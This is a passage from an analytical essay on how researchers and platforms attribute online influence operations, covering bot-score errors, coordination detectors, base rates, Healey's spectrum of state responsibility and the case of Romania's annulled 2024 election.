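Hidden money would not show up in any of this evidence. Linvill told NPR that he could not rule out secret Chinese payments to influencers, though he saw no need for them. Masley found that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party funds some fringe American groups, and that these groups, alongside many angry locals, helped block data centres in one or two places. Masley, who is pro-market and has little sympathy for the backlash, still judges the foreign effect "pretty negligible" so far.

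### From accounts to opinions

The reasoning that turns findings like these into an accusation has a simple form.

1. Accounts run from China say that data centres raise electricity bills.
2. A woman in Ohio says that data centres raise electricity bills.
3. So the woman in Ohio is Chinese, works for China or has fallen for Chinese propaganda.

The first premise is probably true, on OpenAI's evidence, and the second is true of many women in Ohio. The conclusion does not follow, because people can make the same claim independently. The argument would be valid with the added premise that only Chinese operators, people working for them and people who learned it from them say this about electricity bills. That premise is false, because the operators took the point from a newspaper.

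Each version of the conclusion also needs its own evidence. To show that the woman is a Chinese operator, an investigator would need evidence from her account, such as its logins. To show that she works for China, the investigator would need evidence of an arrangement, such as payments or instructions. An opinion that suits Beijing is not evidence of an arrangement.

The third version, that she is a dupe, is more plausible because it does not accuse her of lying. But it claims that the accounts caused her view. For that to be true, they must have posted before she formed it, she must have seen their posts or heard the point from someone who had, and she would probably have thought differently without them. For almost everyone who opposes data centres, the evidence fails to meet the first or second condition. Voters were already evenly divided in August 2025, and the January posts that Linvill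 found had almost no audience. Nobody seems to have tested the third condition.

Agreeing with foreign accounts might be weak evidence against a person, but it becomes weaker the more ordinary people hold the same view. A large majority of Americans told Heatmap's pollsters they shared the view in question, so holding it is hardly evidence against anyone.

A rare claim is more informative about where a narrative began. OpenAI also describes a set of X accounts whose supposed owners complained from late 2025 that their ChatGPT data had been exposed. OpenAI says the claim was entirely false, and it found no sign that genuine accounts with a large reach had repeated it. It linked the accounts to one another by their behaviour. They reposted accounts from a second Chinese-origin campaign, and members of both groups quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours of each other. The narrative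 very probably began with the network. OpenAI was the target of the story and has an interest in dismissing it, though X appears to have acted on its own in suspending the accounts that quoted the tweet. Even so, a worried customer could have repeated the story without being Chinese or working for China.

### Whether to publish at all

If people reason this badly from published findings, companies might do better to remove the accounts quietly. Richards argues that claims of foreign meddling appeal to the industry because they make dissent easier to dismiss. The publishers in the data-centre dispute also had a stake in it. OpenAI's business depends on data centres, and its report describes them as a foundation of American technological leadership. X belongs to Elon Musk, whose AI ventures need them too.

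There is still a good case for publishing. The operators posed as Americans, and readers who argue with them deserve to know that those Americans don't exist, even if the post about bills is accurate. OpenAI says it publishes so that industry, governments and the public can recognise similar attempts. A documented finding can also limit a rumour. O'Leary made his accusation without evidence weeks before OpenAI's report, whereas OpenAI described a real campaign and said it had been ineffective.

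Publication also lets outsiders correct the publisher. DiResta recalls that platforms often used to give researchers the data behind their takedowns, and that the Stanford Internet Observatory produced more than 70 analyses from it between 2019 and 2024. The outside evidence sometimes supported the platform's account and sometimes did not. DiResta's group often repeated that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". Linvill could show that X's announcement was overstated only because X had published a few screenshots and Clemson had kept the data on suspended accounts.

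X published too little, though, and one more sentence could have prevented much of the confusion. If its records agree with Linvill's search, it could have written, "The posts date from January, drew almost no response and repeated arguments already common in the American press." Maguire could still have written that the sentiment started with China, but X's own announcement would have contradicted him.

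### The Yandex chart

The rumour that strikes on Yandex had silenced Russian bots relied on a similar inference, but it did not start from any finding. Ukrainian drones hit three of the company's data centres between 7 and 11 October 2026, and the claim was spreading on X within a day of the third strike. Graphika counted 6.3 million views for six of the most widely shared posts. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was among the politicians who promoted the story.

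An outage could reveal an origin that the operators had hidden, because fake accounts run from servers in one building should stop when that building goes offline. The idea was reasonable, but the evidence that any accounts had stopped was questionable.

Most people relied on a chart from Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites and publishes statistics about it. The chart showed automated visits to websites from Yandex's own network, and these fell to 0.4% of their recent peak on 11 October. Most of these visits come from Yandex's search crawler, a program that fetches web pages for the company's search engine to index, and the crawler stops when Yandex goes offline.

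A social bot, by contrast, is an account that imitates a person on a platform such as X. Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, a study from the German research centre CeMAS, explains that the chart covered "verified bots", automated visitors whose operators Cloudflare has confirmed. These are unlikely to include programs built to pass for humans, which Cloudflare can hardly measure anyway. The story therefore relied on confusing two meanings of "bot". People added to the chart as it spread. One version, with 674,000 views, placed Reform UK's logo beside it and claimed that the party's traffic had collapsed, although the chart contained no data about Reform UK.

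A second chart, posted by Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, did concern the right subject. It showed daily activity around the AfD falling by 30% and then by 56%, but it did not identify a platform or source. Zdechovský wrote that this was telling if confirmed. The next day the French newspaper Le Parisien repeated his claim, with a headline that activity in support of Trump and the AfD had collapsed.

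Graphika tested the claim against accounts that it had already mapped to AfD-related communities. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 of these accounts published 40,365 posts, about 4% fewer than the 42,040 that 1,037 accounts had published the previous Sunday. Comparing Sundays matters because people post differently on weekdays. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38% from one week to the next, so a 4% drop is within the usual variation and is not evidence of a collapse.

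Graphika sells this kind of analysis, and its article invites readers to book a demonstration, so the company benefits from being seen as the place to settle such disputes. But other evidence supports its figures. *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that LetsData, a disinformation monitor, saw no break in the weekly pattern of networks it had already linked to Russia. Watching those networks is a more direct test of whether the strikes silenced them.

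Neither test shows how many Russian accounts there are around the AfD. If ten of Graphika's 1,037 accounts had been Russian and all ten had stopped, the total would barely have changed. An account that kept posting through the outage is not necessarily German either, because its operator might rent a server in another country or have no connection with Yandex. The tests do refute the claim, seen by millions of people, that the strikes silenced a large part of these communities.

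If the rumour had been right and a third of the accounts had stopped posting within the hour, that would have been strong evidence about the origin of those accounts. It would not have shown where the other two-thirds were run from, or where millions of AfD voters got their opinions.

Much of the apparent support for the story came from people who said that social media felt more pleasant. In *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, DiResta (2026) contrasts these impressions with measurements and argues that shrinking access to platform data has made the story harder to check. EU law lets researchers apply for such data, but Holnburger reports that the procedures are slow and that platforms often reject applications. The platforms could have checked where the supposedly silent accounts were logging in from.

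## Coordination and the comparison with ordinary users

Login records can show that twenty operators work in one city, but not that they work together. Outsiders rarely see the arrangement that makes accounts coordinated, such as an instruction, an agreed plan or a single operator behind all of them. They infer it from what the accounts do, and accounts can look coordinated for several other reasons.

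- **Similarity** means that accounts do the same things, for whatever reason. Fans of a singer may all post the same hashtag on the day an album comes out without having agreed to. Mannocci and colleagues would call this spontaneous coordination, which is a broader use of the word than the one here.
- **Automation** means that software posts for the account. A newspaper account that publishes every headline automatically need not be coordinated with any other account.
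- **Inauthenticity** means that account holders misrepresent who they are. Many people who took part online in the Arab Spring hid their identities to avoid government surveillance.

People can also coordinate under their own names. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok reserved tickets they did not intend to use for a Trump rally in Tulsa, and the rally had many empty seats. Facebook's head of security said that the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not try to mislead Facebook's users.

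*Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial version in which a campaign app sends supporters a directive, a language model writes a different caption for each of them, and they post it on their own accounts. Part of the evidence is the companies' own advertising, but journalists have also confirmed clients of one such product in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. The posts differ from one another and come from real people, but a central organiser coordinates them.

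### Bot scores and real people

For years, researchers looked mainly for automation. Their usual tool was Botometer, from Indiana University, which compared more than 1,000 features of a Twitter account with examples of bots and humans. It gave the account a score from 0 to 5, and many researchers counted any account above 2.5 as a bot.

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) report in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* that in April 2018 this rule classified 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later the figure was 0.4%, possibly because Botometer's makers had added those accounts to their examples of humans. Error rates were higher for other groups in the 2019 tests. The tool misclassified 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa, and it classified 61% of the bots in one public collection as human. In *The False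 positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tracked the scores of 4,134 English and German accounts known to be either bots or human for three months. They found the scores imprecise, especially across languages.

Gallwitz and Kreil also checked flagged accounts by hand. They sampled the 197,971 accounts that a study of tweets about vaccines had counted as bots. Of the 121 sampled accounts they could still examine, 116 belonged to humans and showed no sign of automation. Many of these people were doctors or researchers. At least two had been included in the study because they retweeted an appeal, containing the word "vaccinations", for a blood donor for a sick Golden Retriever.

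Bad training examples were one problem, and the choice of threshold was another. Researchers labeled an account a bot if its score was above a threshold, but a sensible threshold depends on how common bots are, which is what they were trying to find out. Among the followers of German political parties, 67% were classified as bots at the usual threshold and 52% at a stricter one. Gallwitz and Kreil examined 109 accounts classified as bots at the stricter threshold and found no bots among them.

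Because they checked only flagged accounts, they could not tell how many bots Botometer had missed. Someone reading an account's posts may also mistake a program that writes well for a person. These limits weaken their broader claim that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot, but their evidence that most flags were wrong is strong.

Some researchers responded by checking Botometer before relying on it. A team studying mask-wearing followed the advice of Rauchfleisch and Kaiser and read through 500 randomly chosen accounts. It found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29, and it ignored the tool's results. *Social Bots* (2023), a handbook chapter, uses Botometer as a case study and ends with practical guidance for researchers. Other teams studied groups of accounts instead of single ones and checked whether the accounts in a group behaved too much alike.

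### How a coordination detector works

Cinus, Minici and Luceri (2024), in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, looked for groups that were promoting particular websites on X, Facebook and Telegram before the 2024 US election. They first turned each account into a vector, which is a list of numbers with one entry for every link that anybody in the data had shared. An entry is large if the account shared that link and few others did. They then compared every pair of accounts by cosine similarity:

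similarity(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The result is 0 if two accounts have no links in common and 1 if their patterns match exactly.

Weighting links by rarity can greatly change how similar two accounts appear. Suppose 10,000 accounts are discussing the container port. The local newspaper's home page has been shared by 9,000 of them, an obscure blog against the port by ten, and an obscure blog about fishing by ten. A common weight is the natural logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared the link, which gives the newspaper 0.1 and each blog 6.9. Anna has shared the newspaper and the port blog, and Ben the newspaper and the fishing blog. Their similarity is 0.5 without weights but about 0.0002 with them, because the only link they have in common is one that nearly everyone has shared. Carla has shared the same two links as Anna, so their similarity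 is 1 either way.

Researchers then join similar accounts in a network, where each account is a point and each line shows how alike two accounts are. They drop the weak lines and look for dense clusters among what remains. Cinus and colleagues also dropped accounts on the edge of the network. To avoid flagging legitimate users, they chose cut-offs strict enough that even the loosest remaining cluster was tightly connected.

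Other detectors compare hashtags, retweets, images, wording or timing. Mannocci and colleagues found that researchers usually choose similarity cut-offs arbitrarily, and that a cut-off that suits one dataset does not carry over to another. They also note that the field lacks null models, which are statistical descriptions of how similar accounts would be without coordination.

Without such a baseline, a detector cannot distinguish coordination from shared interest. Anna and Carla have a similarity of 1 whether they are one operator with two accounts or neighbours who read the same blog. Campaigners who all post a petition on the day it opens will form a dense cluster, and so will news channels that relay the same agencies. The clusters that Cinus and colleagues found promoting Russian-affiliated media on Telegram and X could contain both operators and loyal readers of those outlets, so the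 researchers were right to describe their finding only as evidence of "potential" foreign interference. A better test is to compare the suspected accounts with ordinary users discussing the same subject at the same time.

### Thirteen states, retested

Twitter used to publish the full posting history of networks it had removed and attributed to states. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) counts more than 141 such data sets from 21 countries. In *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues used this archive to study whether governments were running operations together. They mapped the retweets, replies, mentions and quotes between accounts linked to different states, and reported "intentional, strategic interaction amongst thirteen different states".

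Their method assumed much of that conclusion. They treated every interaction between state-linked accounts as a coordinated operation, without testing whether ordinary users interacted in the same way. The interactions were also rare. Only 6,649 of the 4.8 million tweets from accounts linked to Cuba, about 0.14%, engaged with another state's accounts. In the Cuban and Venezuelan case, many of the accounts belonged to "teams" that promoted one another's members, which ordinary people also do to gain followers.

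An interaction can even be hostile. According to Twitter, much of the activity of the accounts linked to Egypt and the United Arab Emirates came from an operation that targeted Qatar and Iran. If one of these accounts replied to an Iranian account, the method would count the reply as cooperation, though it could have been an insult. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the patterns still needed to be compared with ordinary promotion by organisations seeking attention.

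In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) compared influence operations with ordinary users. They used control data that Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024) had assembled for 26 campaigns on Twitter in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*. For each operation, Seckin and colleagues found other accounts that had used one of its hashtags on the same day as the operation, and collected up to 100 posts from each account. They gathered over 13 million posts by 303,000 accounts.

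The table gives the numbers that Pantè and colleagues worked with.

| State | Operation accounts | Control users | One of the thirteen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 3,918 | 80,108 | Yes |
| China | 890 | 76,286 | Yes |
| Iran | 5,902 | 37,232 | Yes |
| Cuba | 503 | 30,099 | Yes |
| Ecuador | 787 | 21,138 | Yes |
| Qatar | 29 | 19,481 | No |
| Egypt and UAE | 3,898 | 10,876 | Yes |
| Venezuela | 611 | 9,745 | Yes |
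| Catalonia | 76 | 2,607 | No |
| Thailand | 455 | 2,549 | No |
| Armenia | 31 | 1,767 | No |
| Spain | 216 | 1,681 | No |
| Ghana and Nigeria | 60 | 1,166 | No |
| Bangladesh | 11 | 929 | No |

They looked for links between states in seven ways. Five were similarities: retweeting the same posts, quickly retweeting the same source, sharing the same links, using the same hashtags and writing similar text. The other two were direct retweets and direct replies between one state's accounts and another's. For these they gave each account a suspiciousness score:

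Score = (S꜀ / S) × (S꜀ / P꜀)

Here S꜀ is the number of times the account retweeted state c's accounts, S is the number of times it retweeted anyone, and P꜀ is the number of original posts that state c's accounts published. Replies were scored the same way. An account that retweets ten times, five of them from a state with 100 posts, scores 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. An account that retweets 1,000 times, five of them from a state with 100,000 posts, scores 0.005 × 0.00005 = 0.00000025. The first account is more suspicious because it is fairly inactive and half of its retweets are from a small foreign campaign.

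For each pair of states, Pantè and colleagues then compared the operation accounts to the control users with the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the two groups behaved alike. They had enough data for 197 of these tests.

No pair of states had a significant connection for any single type of interaction. Adding up all interactions had made Egypt and the UAE look connected with Qatar, but the p-values for that pair were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies, far above the usual limit of 0.05. The lowest p-value Pantè and colleagues list is 0.39, for posts that both the Armenian and the Russian accounts had retweeted.

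If the operation accounts and control users behaved alike and the tests were independent, about ten of the 197 tests would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. None did, and the operation accounts ranked higher than the control users in only nine. The control users therefore seem to have been more connected across the groups than the operation accounts.

The way Seckin and colleagues chose the control users may be part of the reason. They warn that popular hashtags bring in unusually active accounts, some of which may be spammers coordinating for other purposes, such as promoting a cryptocurrency. They also kept the operation accounts' whole histories but only scattered days of the control users' activity. Real collaboration between states might be hard to detect against this baseline.

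Pantè and colleagues acknowledge that choosing users by hashtag can capture a conversation much broader or narrower than the operation's own. They also note that control data exist for only some operations. Six of the thirteen states (Serbia, Turkey, Indonesia, Honduras, Saudi Arabia and Uganda) are missing from these data, so the claim about them remains untested. For the other seven, it is fair to say only that nobody has shown their operations to be more connected than ordinary users, because a high p-value cannot show that they acted separately.

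### Campaigns planted among real channels

Researchers who study real operations seldom know for certain which accounts took part, so they cannot count the accounts a detector missed. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, avoided this problem by creating the campaigns themselves. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and between Israel and Iran from March to August 2025. A language model wrote the posts of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels, which mixed ordinary posts with a fictional story. The researchers inserted these channels into their copy of the data and published nothing on Telegram. They tested five detectors on 20 kinds of campaign, with three versions of each. The detectors looked for identical text, shared links, synchronised posting, similar wording and similar meaning.

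The detectors of identical text, shared links and synchronised posting each worked only on campaigns that showed that particular signal, and operators can easily avoid such simple signals. The detector of similar meaning did much better because it can match a post with a paraphrase or a translation. It found every campaign that pushed its story often, including those in two languages. At a threshold that caught 80% of the campaign channels, it wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of the genuine ones. For a quieter campaign, catching 80% meant wrongly flagging 16.6%.

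Those errors were more common for some kinds of channel than for others. In the quiet campaign, the detector flagged 30% of the channels offering alternative views of geopolitics, 29% of those that compile open-source reports and 27% of those close to Iran. It flagged 16% of the pro-Russian channels, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same agencies or repeat the same official outlets resemble one another even when they are not coordinating.

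The similar-wording detector made different mistakes. During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%). The groups are too small for exact comparisons, but a platform that used either detector alone would have put some political communities under much more suspicion than others.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation of the channels, the "digital twin" of their title. The language model imitated 100 of them based on their posts from March to May, while real messages from 20 official channels supplied the news. Daily attention to the conflict followed a similar pattern in the simulation and in reality, with a correlation of 0.86. But on the first day of the June war, the simulated volume only doubled, while the real volume rose more than tenfold.

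Every detector failed inside the simulation. The detector that compared the meaning of posts wrongly flagged 62 to 72 of the 120 ordinary channels, because by its measure they were about 40 times as similar to one another as the real channels were. One model had written all their posts in response to the same news. If people let language models write more of their real posts, ordinary users may also become harder to tell from a campaign. Some simulated channels repeated the planted stories, and several of these were wrongly flagged, so a detector of this kind can flag people a campaign has persuaded as if they were running it.

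Antonakaki and Ioannidis acknowledge that real operators may build up their accounts for months and adapt when platforms catch them. With at most 195 genuine channels, the 0.3% figure also amounts to only about two wrong flags over three versions of a campaign.

### How many flags are right

Even a true error rate of 0.3% would not mean that 99.7% of flags were right. On a platform with a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to influence operations, a detector might catch 80% of those 1,000 and wrongly flag 0.3% of the rest.

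| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation accounts | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary accounts | 2,997 | 996,003 | 999,000 |
| Total | 3,797 | 996,203 | 1,000,000 |

Only 800 of the 3,797 flags (21%) are right, because ordinary users outnumber operation accounts by 999 to 1. A publisher who called every flagged account "very likely" part of an operation would be badly overconfident, even if the detector had done well in its tests. At the 16.6% error rate for the quiet campaign, the detector would flag 165,834 ordinary accounts, and only about one flag in 200 would be right.

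The same detector's flags are right far more often when the base rate, the share of accounts that belong to operations, is high. Suppose a tip leads investigators to 1,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to an operation. The detector catches 80 of these and wrongly flags about three others, so roughly 97% of its flags are right. A vendor's accuracy figure therefore means little unless the vendor also says how common operation accounts were in the test. A typical *TeleTwin* test had ten planted channels among at most 195 genuine ones, a base rate of about 5%, compared with 0.1% on the imaginary platform.

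A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Suppose investigators examine the login records of all 3,797 flagged accounts, and this check also catches 80% of operation accounts and wrongly implicates 0.3% of ordinary ones. About 640 operation accounts and nine ordinary ones would remain, so nearly 99% of the flags would be right. A second comparison of the accounts' posts would help much less, because both comparisons would probably wrongly flag a channel that relays the same news agencies as its neighbours.

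## State direction and the evidence for it

Even when one operation runs every account in a network, it may be the work of a marketing firm, a political party, a few patriotic hobbyists or a ministry. Investigators can often answer this question only in part, and Smith and colleagues list four levels of precision that an attribution may reach. For the twenty accounts that oppose the container port, the levels would look like this.

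1. **Actors based in a country.** The operators work in country X.
2. **Individuals associated with an organisation.** The operators belong to X's navy, but nobody knows whether their superiors or the government approved the work.
3. **An organisation associated with a country or acting for it.** A marketing firm runs the accounts, and investigators have found its contract with X's government.
4. **Named people working for that organisation on the country's behalf.** Investigators know who wrote the posts and on whose authority.

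Publishers do not always make clear which level they have reached. Platforms sometimes write "individuals associated with" a government or party, and Pamment and Smith could not always tell what the platforms meant. Journalists have called the Internet Research Agency "Kremlin-backed", which does not distinguish between a company the Russian government owns and one that acts on its behalf. The government did not own the agency, but the agency probably acted for it.

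### Where the evidence comes from

Pamment and Smith sort the evidence for an attribution by kind and by source. Technical evidence consists of the digital and financial traces operators leave. Behavioural evidence covers how they work, and contextual evidence covers what they post, when, and whom it might benefit. Each kind can come from open sources, companies' private records, or classified intelligence.

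| Source | Technical | Behavioural | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Website registrations, IP addresses, business ties | Posting times, reposts, networks of followers | Narratives, language, political events |
| Proprietary | Platforms' internal records | The same, plus private accounts and groups | The same, plus earlier takedowns |
| Classified | Intercepted communications, platform data obtained by warrant | Intercepts and human sources | Secret assessments of a state's aims |

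The framework's fourth column is a legal and ethical assessment, in which the publisher considers whether naming a culprit is proportionate, lawful and politically wise. This assessment affects what the publisher announces, but it is not evidence of who was responsible. In April 2020, for example, the EU's diplomatic service reportedly softened a report on Covid-19 disinformation after pressure from Beijing, although the evidence about China had not changed.

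Two of the cases that Smith and colleagues use to test the framework show how much technical evidence can vary in strength. After the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, searched for replacement websites. They attributed a site to RT only if it matched on at least two technical indicators, such as an IP address and a Google Analytics code, which sends a site's visitor statistics to its owner's account. Some of the sites also used RT's own name servers, the machines that direct visitors to a web address. Someone unconnected to RT would have little reason to use any of these. Because RT is a state outlet, identifying it as the operator also largely settled the question of state direction.

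The other case is a website that spread a false story about Ukrainian children deported to Spain. It belongs to a foundation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Internet Research Agency. Smith and colleagues note that the site's registered owner is a "private person", that it shares an IP address with about 1,700 other sites, and that it uses free security certificates renewed every 90 days. They accept that each feature is common among harmless sites but argue that the combination increases confidence. The combination probably adds very little, because cheap web hosting often comes with all three. The foundation's public connection with Prigozhin is far better evidence, and it can be found without technical analysis.

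### Why logins rarely reveal a sponsor

Login records can show roughly where operators are, and a shared device or office address may link their accounts to a company. These records usually don't identify the company's client, because the client pays through a bank and sends instructions by email or in person.

Pamment and Smith conclude that a platform's technical analysis cannot connect a contractor with an undisclosed client, and that only outside evidence, such as financial trails or private messages, could do so. They drew on a database of 520 entries about platform takedowns, about two-thirds of which named an actor. Public relations, marketing and communications companies were the largest category of named actors, at 21%, while governments made up 7%. Some of those companies may well have been working for governments.

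Suppose the marketing firm behind the port accounts has ten clients, one of them a foreign government. If every client is equally likely to order such work, identifying the firm gives only a starting estimate of one in ten that the government ordered the posts. Their subject may raise that estimate, but the rival port company also has an obvious motive.

That motive also gives the rival a reason to arrange a false flag, an operation designed to look like somebody else's. The rival could ask the firm to copy the foreign government's slogans and the mistakes its citizens often make in English. If a platform exposed the accounts, the foreign government would get the blame. Pamment and Smith warn that asking "who benefits?" can mislead an investigator for this reason. Login records are harder to fake than slogans, but an operator can still rent a server in the country it wants to frame.

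### Healey's spectrum of state responsibility

Governments can be involved to very different degrees. In 2012 Jason Healey, an American expert on cyber conflict, proposed a ten-stage scale for cyberattacks. He thought policymakers needed to know which state to hold responsible more than who carried out the attack. Smith and colleagues adapted the scale to influence operations.

In the first stage, "state-prohibited", a government tries to stop the activity, and in the second, "state-prohibited-but-inadequate", it would like to but lacks the means. Smith and colleagues doubt that these two stages apply well to influence operations, because most such operations break no law and a government that tried to suppress them all might have to censor its own citizens. The other eight stages are easier to apply.

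| Stage | What the government does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Knows about the operation and chooses not to act | Signs that officials knew |
| Encouraged | Encourages independent operators as a matter of policy | Officials endorse or repeat the narrative, which suits the state's aims |
| Shaped | Gives independent operators some support | Informal contact with officials; narratives that change when the state's do |
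| Coordinated | Coordinates the operators and helps them, often secretly | Shared information, procurement contracts or technical support |
| Ordered | Has proxies run the operation on its behalf | Direct command, with substantial money or technical help |
| Rogue-conducted | Has officials who take part without its approval | Proof that nobody authorised them |
| Executed, integrated | Runs the operation with its own staff and resources | Direct government control |

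The differences between "encouraged", "shaped" and "coordinated" are easy to miss. Suppose the marketing firm's owner started the port accounts himself because he dislikes the country that would build the port. The foreign ministry's spokeswoman quotes one of the posts with approval, state television picks up the story, and the owner posts more in response. If the ministry does this as a matter of policy, the operation is state-encouraged, even though no official has spoken to him.

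The operation becomes state-shaped if the owner has lunch with an official he knows, who mentions that the port's loans are a weaker point than the taxes, and the accounts start posting about loans the following week. The official hasn't given an order or paid for the posts. It becomes state-coordinated if the ministry sends the firm a list of local journalists, lends it software and tells it when other groups will post, so that they can act together.

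The platform's records would look much the same in all three versions, with twenty accounts in one office. An outsider might notice the switch from taxes to loans, but the owner could have read about the loans in a ministry press release. A change in the narrative suggests shaping only if investigators have some reason to think officials and operators were in touch. Smith and colleagues suggest that a government might answer a state-shaped operation with a diplomatic protest and a state-integrated one with sanctions, so a mistake about the stage could have serious consequences.

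### The corruption campaign, step by step

Smith and colleagues tested their framework most fully on a campaign about corruption in Ukraine, which they rated "state-shaped to state-coordinated" with high confidence. Analysts at a Ukrainian government centre and the company Osavul collected more than 130,000 messages about corruption from July to December 2023 and grouped some of them into 86 incidents.

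The evidence for coordination is good. In a subset of 50 incidents, several Telegram channels reposted the same content within one to three minutes. Many posts came from a single channel, and some of the channels that forwarded them imitated local Ukrainian media. In one incident, 11 accounts left 19 almost identical comments under posts by Ukrainian news outlets. The wording matched templates from a Telegram channel called Digital Army of Russia, which gives its followers texts to post and instructions for posting them.

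The evidence for a state's role is much weaker. The templates show that somebody organised the commenters, but Smith and colleagues give no evidence that officials run Digital Army of Russia, and patriotic volunteers could also run it. They found that Russian state media amplified the narratives, which fits the term "encouraged". Their own criteria for "coordinated" call for evidence such as shared information, technical support or contracts. They had no contracts, and they inferred technical support from the use of bots and other infrastructure, which a private sponsor could also afford.

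They also count some evidence twice. Their summary lists "simultaneous posting" as technical evidence and "coordinated posting" as behavioural evidence, although both describe the same reposts. They rule out rogue officials because the messages matched Russia's national aims, but earlier in the report they accept that a rogue operation's messages may also match the official line.

Bayes' rule shows roughly how much each kind of evidence should count. Suppose an investigator thinks a network is equally likely to be coordinated by a government or run by independent supporters. Perhaps 95% of coordinated networks would repeat the government's line, but so would 80% of the supporters' networks. Seeing a network repeat the line therefore multiplies the odds of coordination by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, which raises the probability from 50% to only 54%. A contract is much stronger evidence. If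 investigators would find one in 30% of coordinated cases and 1% of the others, finding it multiplies the odds by 30 and raises the probability from 50% to about 97%.

With the same invented figures, failing to find a contract lowers the probability only from 50% to about 41%, so Smith and colleagues are right that missing documents do not refute their case. But missing documents cannot strengthen it either, and matching messages add little.

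A better defence would rely on Russia's record. An analyst who knows how many similar campaigns were traced to the Russian state might reasonably start well above 50%. The label would then rest mainly on those earlier campaigns, and its publisher should say so. Based only on the evidence Smith and colleagues present, "encouraged" seems very likely and "shaped" plausible, while "coordinated" is closer to a guess. In their conclusions, they place the campaign between "state-shaped and state-directed". "State-directed" isn't on Healey's spectrum, and many readers would take it to mean that Moscow gave the orders, although they concede that open sources do not prove direct command.

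### What software can and cannot settle

Software did much of the work in the corruption case and can do the same in others. It can collect posts, compare timestamps, trace reposts to an early source and check which websites share an owner's codes. It can also help sort what it finds under DISARM, a catalogue of about 391 manipulation techniques.

Interpreting the results still takes judgement. Smith and colleagues examined a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel with more than three million subscribers. Its engagement rate was 55%, and anything above 50% is generally considered abnormal. A program can calculate the rate, but bots, purchased views or an unusually loyal audience could explain it. Someone has to look for evidence that would distinguish these explanations, decide whether two clues are independent, and judge whether a relationship amounts to encouragement or command.

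A language model could fill in Healey's spectrum automatically, but it would probably overstate state responsibility. Smith and colleagues list 18 points that may help to place an operation on the spectrum. A model that reads posts and news can check whether the operation benefits a state, echoes its narratives or appears in its media, but it cannot check for secret payments or instructions unless somebody supplies the documents. If it relies only on the points it can check, it will find some degree of state responsibility in any domestic campaign that a foreign government likes. It should record the other points as "unknown", and users should not read "unknown" as "yes" or "no".

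### Romania's annulled election

These questions can be hard to answer when a government has to act within days, as in Romania in 2024. On 24 November Călin Georgescu, a little-known ultranationalist, came first in the opening round of the presidential election with almost 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. On 4 December the president declassified notes that the security services had presented to the defence council. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the court annulled the whole election.

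The notes contained several claims that people soon treated as one. The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) described attacks by a "cyber state actor" on election computer systems. The domestic intelligence agency had found login details for election websites on criminal platforms of Russian origin. Even if Russia was responsible for those attacks, that would not establish who promoted Georgescu on TikTok.

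The services described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became more active two weeks before the vote. According to VSquare, an investigative journalism outlet, each had its own IP address, which made the network harder to detect, and supporters received instructions on what to post through a Telegram channel. The operation also used 797 accounts created in 2016 that had been almost inactive until 11 November. OSW's *Romania constitutional court annuls presidential election* (2024), an analysis from a Polish research centre, reports that the services inferred the involvement of a "state actor" from the campaign's reach and level of coordination. They did not name the state but indirectly pointed to Russia.

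A rich backer and organised supporters could have produced much of what the services saw, with or without help from Moscow. The declassified documents also named Bogdan Peșchir, the owner of a Romanian IT company, as having spent about €1 million promoting Georgescu on TikTok. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) describes Telegram as an unofficial command hub closely linked to Georgescu's own campaign.

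The most direct sign of a Russian state organisation came from TikTok. UNN's *Romanian intelligence tells of Russian interference in presidential elections* reports that TikTok had told the authorities about a network linked to Sputnik and aimed at people in Romania and Moldova. The network shows Russian interest in Romania, but it may have been unrelated to the 25,000 accounts.

The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note* also pointed to Russia, but on different evidence. The ministry found about 130 TikTok accounts whose owners had posted videos about the qualities a president should have. A "possibly fake" company had recruited them through an online marketplace, paying about 400 lei per 20,000 followers. Most did not know they were promoting a particular candidate. Comments under the videos then named Georgescu, and the ministry suspected that some came from fake accounts.

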